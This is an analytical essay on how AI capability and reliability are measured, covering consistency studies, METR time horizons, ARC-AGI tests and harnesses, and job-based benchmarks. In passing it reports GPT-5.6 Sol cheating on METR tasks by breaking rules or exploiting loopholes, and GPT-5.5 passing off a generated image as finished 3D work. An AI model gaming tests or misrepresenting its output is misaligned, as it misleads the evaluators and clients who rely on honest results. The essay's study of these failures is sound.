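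A stronger model, GPT-5, showed the same mixture on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an even chance on every task would succeed in all six of six attempts on only one task in 64, so GPT-5 was much more consistent than a success rate near 50% suggests. But an employer can only use this consistency by knowing beforehand which tasks the model always gets right, and they can't tell that from a task's length.

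*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides consistency further. An agent that approves an expense claim one day and refuses an identical one the next lacks outcome consistency. If it always reaches the same decision but takes different steps each time, it lacks trajectory consistency, which makes its work hard to audit. If the cost or waiting time varies a lot, it lacks resource consistency. The paper tested 14 models on two benchmarks for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

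These tests are the most direct evidence that reliability lags behind average success. They are weaker evidence that reliability is a separate ability, because it is hard to compare how fast two measures improve when they use different units. For example, a rise in consistency from 90% to 95% looks small, but it halves the inconsistency. Even if reliability improves more slowly, models could keep the same order on both measures, and one ranking would still describe them.

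### Reworded tasks

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Philippe Laban and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all in one message or a piece at a time from a simulated user. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. Repeating each conversation let the researchers measure both a model's aptitude, meaning how well it did in its best runs, and the gap between its best and worst runs. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while the gap more than doubled.

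When the models received all their instructions at once, much as in a benchmark, those with more aptitude also tended to be more reliable, as the single-scale view predicts. But all of them were very unreliable when the instructions came in pieces, whatever their aptitude.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems. For example, they added to a problem about counting kiwis that five were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65 percentage points, but o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, lost only 17.5. Here robustness did improve with general ability, though 17.5 points is still a large drop for work that requires reliable arithmetic.

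Besides varying in wording, real tasks can be vague, give no clear feedback or allow no second try. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counted 16 such kinds of "messiness" in METR's software tasks. Each additional one lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 points for messier and cleaner tasks alike. Even the messiest task scored only 8 out of 16, however, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

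### Knowing when to give up

A system that can't do a task may still be reliable if it reports that it can't. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly, but about three out of four of its answers are wrong. The newer model often gives no answer, and when it does answer, it is wrong a little over half the time. OpenAI's explanation is that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up rewarding guesses. If so, this part of reliability depends on what developers choose to reward, and can change a great deal while knowledge stays the same.

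### How small errors add up

Kremer's arithmetic about teams also applies to one worker who does every step. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct mistakes, will finish a 100-step job without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). They would need 99.3% accuracy at each step to do this half the time, and 99.99% to do it 99% of the time.

METR (2026), in an analysis of its own statistical methods, mentions research suggesting that humans fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. By the same arithmetic, they would get through 100 trivial steps only 37% to 61% of the time. People complete long projects anyway, presumably because they notice and fix most of their mistakes. If the worker in the example caught and fixed nine mistakes in ten, their chance of success would rise from 37% to 90%.

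AI systems have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Of 32 failed attempts by the later model o1, only two failed for that reason. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it. The tasks o1 failed were harder, though, since it could already do the easier ones.

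### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon combines many of these errors into one number. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The shortest are questions such as which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest asks for a large speed-up of a program that simulates trading. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks so that the researchers could time them, and each AI model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve for each model:

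chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes people, and h, the model's 50% time horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a high β succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than h and almost none longer, while a model with a low β sometimes fails at short tasks and sometimes succeeds at long ones.

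The curve also gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks of that length. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as that of older models. If the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon times [(1 − p)/p]^(1/β), these two figures give a β of about 0.58. The formula then puts the 99% horizon at 0.11 minutes, or about seven seconds.

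The estimate implies that a model that can do half of all five-hour programming jobs is 99% dependable only on tasks of seven seconds. This surprising figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. A curve based on the normal distribution can pass through the same two points and give a 99% horizon of 25 seconds. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model when parts break, gives 2.5 seconds. A Cauchy curve, which makes extreme results much more likely, gives far less than a billionth of a second. METR has fitted both Weibull and Cauchy curves to its data as alternatives.

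The data can't show which shape is right so far from the middle. The original suite had 66 tasks of under a minute, so eight attempts at each would give 528 attempts. At a 99% success rate, a model would fail about five of them. A single task with a mistake in its answer key would produce eight failures, enough to pull the measured rate below 99%. METR therefore doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

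### Whether reliability has a scale of its own

One way to test the two views is to compare the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon across models. If the ratio is the same for every model, a model's 80% horizon can be calculated from its 50% horizon, so reliability is the same scale measured at a higher success rate. If the ratio varies, two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons, so reliability is partly a separate ability.

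A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. The ratio of the first to the second is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on β, the slope of the logistic curve relating success to task length. If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute and nobody repaired them, the ratio would be 3.1. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The ratio is higher partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve.

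Three models released in 2025 had these results on the original suite.

| Model | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | about 15 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 (75 to 350) | 32 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 27 | 10.7 |

The ratio nearly triples. Between the last two models, which came out within weeks of each other, the 50% horizon grew by 78% while the 80% horizon shrank. This appears to support the several-abilities view. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also finds that the curves have tended to flatten as models improve, though with a lot of noise.

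But the intervals in the table are very wide, and they cover only the 50% horizon. The ratio is probably at least as uncertain, because it also depends on the slope. METR later found a mistake in its calculation that had made every curve slightly too flat, raising the strongest models' 50% horizons and lowering nearly every model's 80% horizon. It also enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, on which METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Thomas Kwa, replying to a reanalysis called *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, put METR's 80% horizon for what he took to be the same model at 42 minutes. With that figure, the ratio for Opus 4.5 is 7.6 instead of 10.7.

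Results on a few short tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about 10. METR then altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. This happened because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, and the ratio fell below 4.5.

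Most of the variation in the table could therefore be noise. METR tested this indirectly by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and predicting the results it had left out. Its predictions were most accurate when every model had the same slope. On METR's figures for Opus 4.6, that shared slope implies a ratio of about 5. Between 2019 and 2025, the 80% horizon also doubled about every 204 days and the 50% horizon about every 207. This evidence favors the single-scale view, although the measurements could easily miss a twofold difference in dependability between models.

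Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon means. The reanalysis that Kwa replied to allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at only 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. Kwa thinks METR's method is closer to the second definition, yet METR's figure of 15 minutes is closer to the first estimate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

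The ratio cannot detect inconsistency because the curve, like a total benchmark score, doesn't record whether a model fails the same tasks every time. A constant ratio would show that success falls with task length in the same way for all models, but the repeated-attempt studies would still be needed to measure how erratic each model is.

### People on the same tasks

In METR's timings, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the seconds-long tasks, or 95%. GPT-4 got 98% of these tasks right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of them right. The human figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had dropped any task that more than one person failed.

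On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded. Fitting the usual curve gives people a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this horizon is artificially low. The pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early to move on to a task where they expected to earn more, and some people lacked the right expertise.

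According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the same human curve predicts 22% success on 16-hour tasks. Combined with the 1.5-hour horizon, this implies a slope of about 0.53 and a ratio of about 13, higher than for any model in the table. The 99% horizon for these skilled professionals would be one second. Software engineers can be trusted for longer than that, so the seven seconds for Opus 4.5 should not cause much worry either. The human curve is flat partly because it pools many people with different skills, and a single expert's curve would probably be steeper.

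The same post compares GPT-5 with these human results and finds the model more reliable than people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. If better human data confirmed this reversal, it would be evidence against a single scale, because the ranking would depend on task length. But people with less reason to give up would do better on the long tasks, so the point where people overtake the model may be earlier.

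People also gain more from familiarity than these figures suggest. METR gave some of its own programming chores to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The easiest chore for the staff was adding simple comments to ten files, which took them under five minutes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed all of about 30 attempts at it. These are old models, but the example shows why consistency is not enough. They failed consistently, and nobody would have predicted that from how easy the chore was for the staff.

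### What counts as success

All these figures depend on researchers being able to tell a success from a failure. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same basic harness. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to get a passing score.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the horizon to over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, and R&D World reports that the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable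 with its current tasks.

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or more than a year and a half of progress at METR's estimate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023. The whole gap comes from how the testers score the same attempts. Someone who wants to know the most the model can do might reasonably care about the higher figures. An employer would probably use the lowest, since a pharmacist doesn't become more reliable by altering the log to show that every prescription was correct.

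## Tests of how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations

Outside contractors were much slower than METR's staff at its programming chores because the code was new to them. An adaptable worker catches up quickly. It is hard to test whether an AI system can do the same, because training data drawn from much of the internet already includes something like most of the tasks a tester could think of. Testers therefore have to invent situations that nobody has written about.

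### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The best-known test is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old solutions doesn't help.

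ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept this format but used rules with several steps. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is very easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To test reasoning rather than knowledge, the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

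The late scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | Typical time for a person | Early AI score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30 seconds a puzzle | about 20% (2020 contest winner) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5 minutes a puzzle | at most 3% (OpenAI's o3, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 minutes a game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100%, using OpenAI's memory management |

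AI systems took longest to do well on the first version of ARC-AGI. Language models did badly on it regardless of size, and progress sped up only with reasoning models. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that one of these, o3, scored 41% to 53% on the first version and no more than 3% on the second. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster, from 0.5% in March 2026 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September.

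Practice may explain part of the rise in scores on the first two versions. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The foundation believes that this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbers for the colours, such as 3 for green, though nobody had told it the numbering. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and made the hidden ones harder and deliberately different.

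### What people score

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a typical person can. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each had one attempt at a game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of about ten people finished it. A game that just one person in five could finish would pass about 62% of the time. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

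A system's score on each level is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the median number among the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Being faster than people earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level but not for an unfinished one.

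Systems that perform very differently can get the same total score. A system would score 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the median, or if it played 63% of the games perfectly and never worked out the rest. Astra is probably closer to the second case, because ARC Prize found that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

People who don't finish a level have no effect on h, so most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low figure, but this one is plausible given how many attempts failed. So even Astra's 62.7% is probably better than an ordinary person would score, especially since it comes from the harder hidden games.

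The score does not include cost. Astra's run cost $26,098, or about $475 a game if it played each of the 55 games in that set once. The human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

### How much of the adapting the harness does

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. OpenAI complained in July that this harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. A person under these limits would have to work out the game again before each move, with only a notepad. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

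ARC Prize now also tests models with their developers' own memory management. The figures below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its table of results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Maker's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

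Memory management gives a model no information about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. With memory management, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7%, against 35.2% with the standard harness. The fairer figure for comparing Astra with the people in San Francisco is 99.9%, because they also remembered what they had just done.

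The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself, which may be why Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses to it with the makers' own harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large jump from Sol's 7.8%.

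Other harnesses do some of the adapting for the model. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen and plan its moves inside it. The San Francisco testers had to find a method themselves. The 99% comes from games anyone can study, and ARC Prize has not verified it. Zeng and Wang's team also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

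Success with a harness is stronger evidence if the harness works on games its designers have never seen, as the makers' memory management did. But outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The formula would leave out that experience because it counts only the actions a system takes during the test.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). ARC Prize replied that it was "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It also said that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life.

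The foundation's position is more consistent than it can look. It may seem to be changing its standard for AGI, particularly as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported that the foundation described ARC-AGI-3 as a warning of true AGI. But the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it builds each test around a remaining gap between AI and humans. Failing such a test is strong evidence against AGI, while passing shows only that one gap has closed. The weakness is that no test the foundation builds can show that AGI has arrived, and the only sign would be its designers running out of ideas for the next one. Faisal reports that the next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which is closer to the Einstein standard.

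OpenAI's claim has a different problem. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and nobody pays for these games.

### Whether the scores support a single scale

In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argued that breadth of knowledge and fluid reasoning were "orthogonal", because language models scored over 90% on many knowledge tests and below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. But this gap shows only that ARC-AGI-2 was harder, not that the two abilities are unrelated. Pupils could all score about 90% in French and 20% in physics, and the best at French could still be the best at physics. By November 2026, the leading models scored above 90% on both kinds of test.

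Models that score higher on ARC-AGI-2 also tend to score higher on ARC-AGI-3. Among the nine models in ARC Prize's table that are dated between 7 October and 17 November 2026 and have results on both tests, the rank correlation is 0.88. The models are nearly the same age, so general progress over time can't explain the correlation, which favours the single-scale view.

The sizes of the scores fit that view less well. Four of the nine models scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, and the other five scored below 6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, where an average person would get about half. People who can solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can presumably work out many of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so this gap looks like a sign of separate abilities. But it may instead come from memory management, which the makers of at least three of the four top models supplied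 and the weaker models may not have had.

As with other benchmarks, the scores could also be correlated because a few rich companies worked on the same famous tests. The case for a single scale would be much stronger if the nine models ranked in the same order on an unfamiliar kind of task that no developer had prepared for.

### Computer tasks and teamwork

Computer-use tests include some of the messiness of ordinary life, almost all of which ARC's designers removed. In OSWorld 2.0, a system completes tasks by operating a computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and the times come from simulations.

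Astra's percentage is lower on OSWorld than on ARC-AGI-3, but the two percentages measure different things. OSWorld doesn't lower a model's score for taking more actions than a person, and its figures compare two models, so they don't show whether a person would have done better. OSWorld also tests both knowledge and adaptability. A model has read many instructions for common programs, so it can often rely on knowledge where an ARC player has to explore.

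Working with others requires a different kind of adjustment, because teammates don't follow fixed rules. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) reports results from a platform game in which a virtual rope ties the players together. Teams of people won 84% of their games, and teams of AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, won 14%. AI teams did worse as they grew from two players to four. Mixed teams of two people and one AI system did better when a person set the strategy.

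The gap between the human win rate of 84% and the models' 14% is probably real, since chance is very unlikely to explain it even with only 25 human games. But the source is a press release from a company that sells evaluations, and the 14% averages strong and weak models. A platform game may also reward quick reactions, whereas ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move. The models could therefore have done badly because they were slow, clumsy or bad teammates, and only being bad teammates would be a failure to adapt to people.

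### Learning a job

A successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took people about eight minutes. A new employee keeps learning through a month of full-time work, which is about 160 hours, or more than a thousand times as long. Today's models do most of their learning before release, and while they work they depend on notes, summaries and whatever history the harness keeps. The gap between the two ARC harnesses shows how much this memory matters even over a few hundred moves.

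The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a test of learning on the job in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of remote work for either an AI system or a skilled professional, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional. The judge keeps the job secret beforehand so that developers can't train the system for it. The article reports no results.

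His test would fit the average-worker standard well, but it wouldn't measure adaptability separately from prior knowledge. A model trained on a million call transcripts could match the professional on the first morning and learn nothing afterwards. Testers could fix this by recording performance each day. Suppose a new employee handles 40% of calls correctly on the first day and 90% on the twentieth, while an AI system handles 80% on both days. The system knew more at the start, but the employee adapted and became better at the job. The test would also have to last for weeks, and the employer would have to change some of the rules halfway through, as the experimenters did with the 75 computer decisions, so few companies would want to run it.

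### Questions that most people find trivial

The chatbots that recommended walking to the repair shop without the car failed at something even simpler. The Indian Express does not report how often each chatbot gave that answer, and its story predates the models of late 2026, so it provides no failure rate for current systems.

Asking a model a famous trick question today would not show how often it fails on unfamiliar ones, because the question and its answer get into training data and the model may have memorized them. But anecdotes exaggerate the failure rate, since people try many questions and publish the one that fools the machine. Measuring the rate would require a large set of new questions, written without first checking which ones the models get wrong, and given to ordinary people as well. If a model failed one such question in 50, a tester would need about 150 of them to have a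 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

OpenAI's private LifeVal test consists of challenging everyday tasks. The new GPT-6.2 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on it at about a seventh of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This suggests that everyday competence is improving, but the comparison does not show how often either model fails at tasks people find easy.

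A failure rate of one in 50 would matter more for an agent that acts on its own than for a chatbot that gives advice. Someone using a chatbot would usually notice that it had forgotten the car, but an agent could book the repair, cancel the taxi and tell the customer to walk over before anyone checked.

### Moravec's paradox and robots

Moravec's paradox predicts this kind of profile. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was easier to give a computer an adult's skill at draughts than a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking across a cluttered room is a very hard problem, but it feels easy to people because they inherit the machinery for it.

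A second explanation is that machines lack the data. The Indian Express points out that the internet records what people do online but contains comparatively little about the physical world. People rarely write down how to pick up a wet glass, for example. If this is the main obstacle, robots should improve as companies collect recordings of movement. On Moravec's account, they might also need far more computing or better designs. The two explanations are compatible, and both could apply to the repair shop, since people rarely write that a car has to be present for its repair.

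The paradox has exceptions. Ordinary conversation is easy for people and was once extremely hard for computers, but language models now manage it well, presumably because they have so much text to learn from. Robots have also improved. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If the other 4% are sorted wrongly, someone would need to correct 40 parts a day on a line that handles 1,000. A factory is also one of the most predictable places a robot can work. Asking the robot to make tea in a stranger's kitchen would be a better test of adaptability.

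ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether the paradox still holds, because its games wait for each move so that reflexes don't matter. A system could get a perfect score and still be unable to tie a shoelace. Someone who believes in a single scale could reply that tying shoelaces isn't intelligence, which raises another form of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's difficulty about vision.

### Smooth competence and narrow strength

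Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, contrasts the even, general competence of ordinary people with the deep but narrow ability of outliers. An ordinary person can learn to cook, drive, handle complaints and use a new phone, all to an acceptable standard. If this is right, getting from the average worker to Einstein means giving up breadth for depth, and the two do not belong on one scale.

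For human outliers, the contrast is probably too strong. Broad mental abilities correlate at about 0.6 in people. Someone four standard deviations above average on one ability (about one person in 30,000) would on average be 2.4 standard deviations above average on another, which is better than about 99% of people. Their other abilities would look weak only in comparison with their best one. AI systems could be narrower than this, with some abilities below those of an ordinary person.

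Testing this would take a large set of newly invented tasks from many areas of life, including some with physical objects or other people. Randomly chosen adults, people exceptional in one field and AI systems would all attempt them, with the same time to learn. The testers would convert each score to a percentile among the randomly chosen adults, as in Google DeepMind's proposal. They would need to choose the tasks before seeing how the AI systems did, since a set built from known failures would make any system's abilities look uneven.

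The informative result would be each participant's score on their worst tasks. Kamradt's contrast predicts that ordinary people's worst results are close to their average, and that exceptional people have some very poor ones. If exceptional people's worst results were still better than an ordinary person's average, they would fit on a single scale, but an AI system with the same best results and much lower worst results would not.

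Each person in ARC Prize's study played about nine games, so some of the data needed to compare people's results across games may already exist. On one public game, four of the ten players finished all six levels and two finished none. If the same few people failed at nearly every game, most ordinary people are smooth in Kamradt's sense, but if each person failed at different games, ordinary competence is more jagged than it looks.

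## Performance on paid work

An AI system can be outstanding at mathematics and poor at office work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On MBABench 2.0, in which AI systems build financial models in spreadsheets, Astra scored 15.8%, the best result in the rankings on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. A person who could solve the mathematics problems could probably learn the spreadsheet work in a few weeks. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, and the gap may partly mean that MBABench is a harsh test. Tests that compare AI systems with professionals on the same tasks are more informative.

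### Tests built from real jobs

AI systems do best on OpenAI's GDPval. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. Other professionals compare the AI system's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

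Scores are far lower on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three specialists judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% by July 2026.

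Better conditions explain part of that rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that systems now get up to 24 hours per project, more software, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while other models had $50. But an earlier round of upgrades still left Claude Opus 4.5 at 4%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), so better models probably account for much of the gain.

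*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of California, Berkeley, has the widest coverage, with tasks from 55 fields of work that people do on computers. Yiyou Sun, a core author, told FrontierNews.ai that his team wanted to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027 (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*). The team asked over 250 experts for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24% of the public tasks, and no system completed more than one of the 38 hardest.

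By late November, a few months later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had completed 45.9% of the 122 tasks in a revised version of the exam, and Astra had completed 42.6%, according to Snorkel AI. The tasks changed, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier result, but models no longer score below 25% on this exam.

| Test | Time a person needs | Who decides | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
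| GDPval | 7 hours on average | Professionals, who choose between the AI system's work and a person's | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours on average | Specialists, who ask whether a client would accept it | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Often days or weeks | Mostly automatic checks against a hidden answer | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

### Why the scores differ

Task length explains less about how well models do than one might expect. Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that took people about two hours each, compared with seven for GDPval. Yet in February 2026 the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Within the RLI, success does not fall as projects get longer, so METR's time horizon would poorly summarize models' performance on it. The Center for AI Safety notes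 that current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but can finish in minutes some coding that would take a person hours.

The type of output required matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, while RLI projects involve video, sound and three-dimensional models. For one RLI project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its three-dimensional model was crude and had no surface detail.

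Measured performance also depends on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.25%. Catching the fake bathroom required opening the project in design software and inspecting it, which AI agents do badly. The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be adequate for comparing models, but not for deciding whether one could replace a freelancer.

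Even reliable judges can apply very different standards. GDPval's judges choose the better of two pieces of work, so a report with a serious mistake can win if the expert's report is duller or also has mistakes. Agents' Last Exam counts a task as passed only when the system meets every requirement. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score there was 77.4% with partial credit, but it fully passed only 45.9% of tasks. Much of the difference between "almost as good as a professional" and "fails half the time" comes from how a test counts unfinished work.

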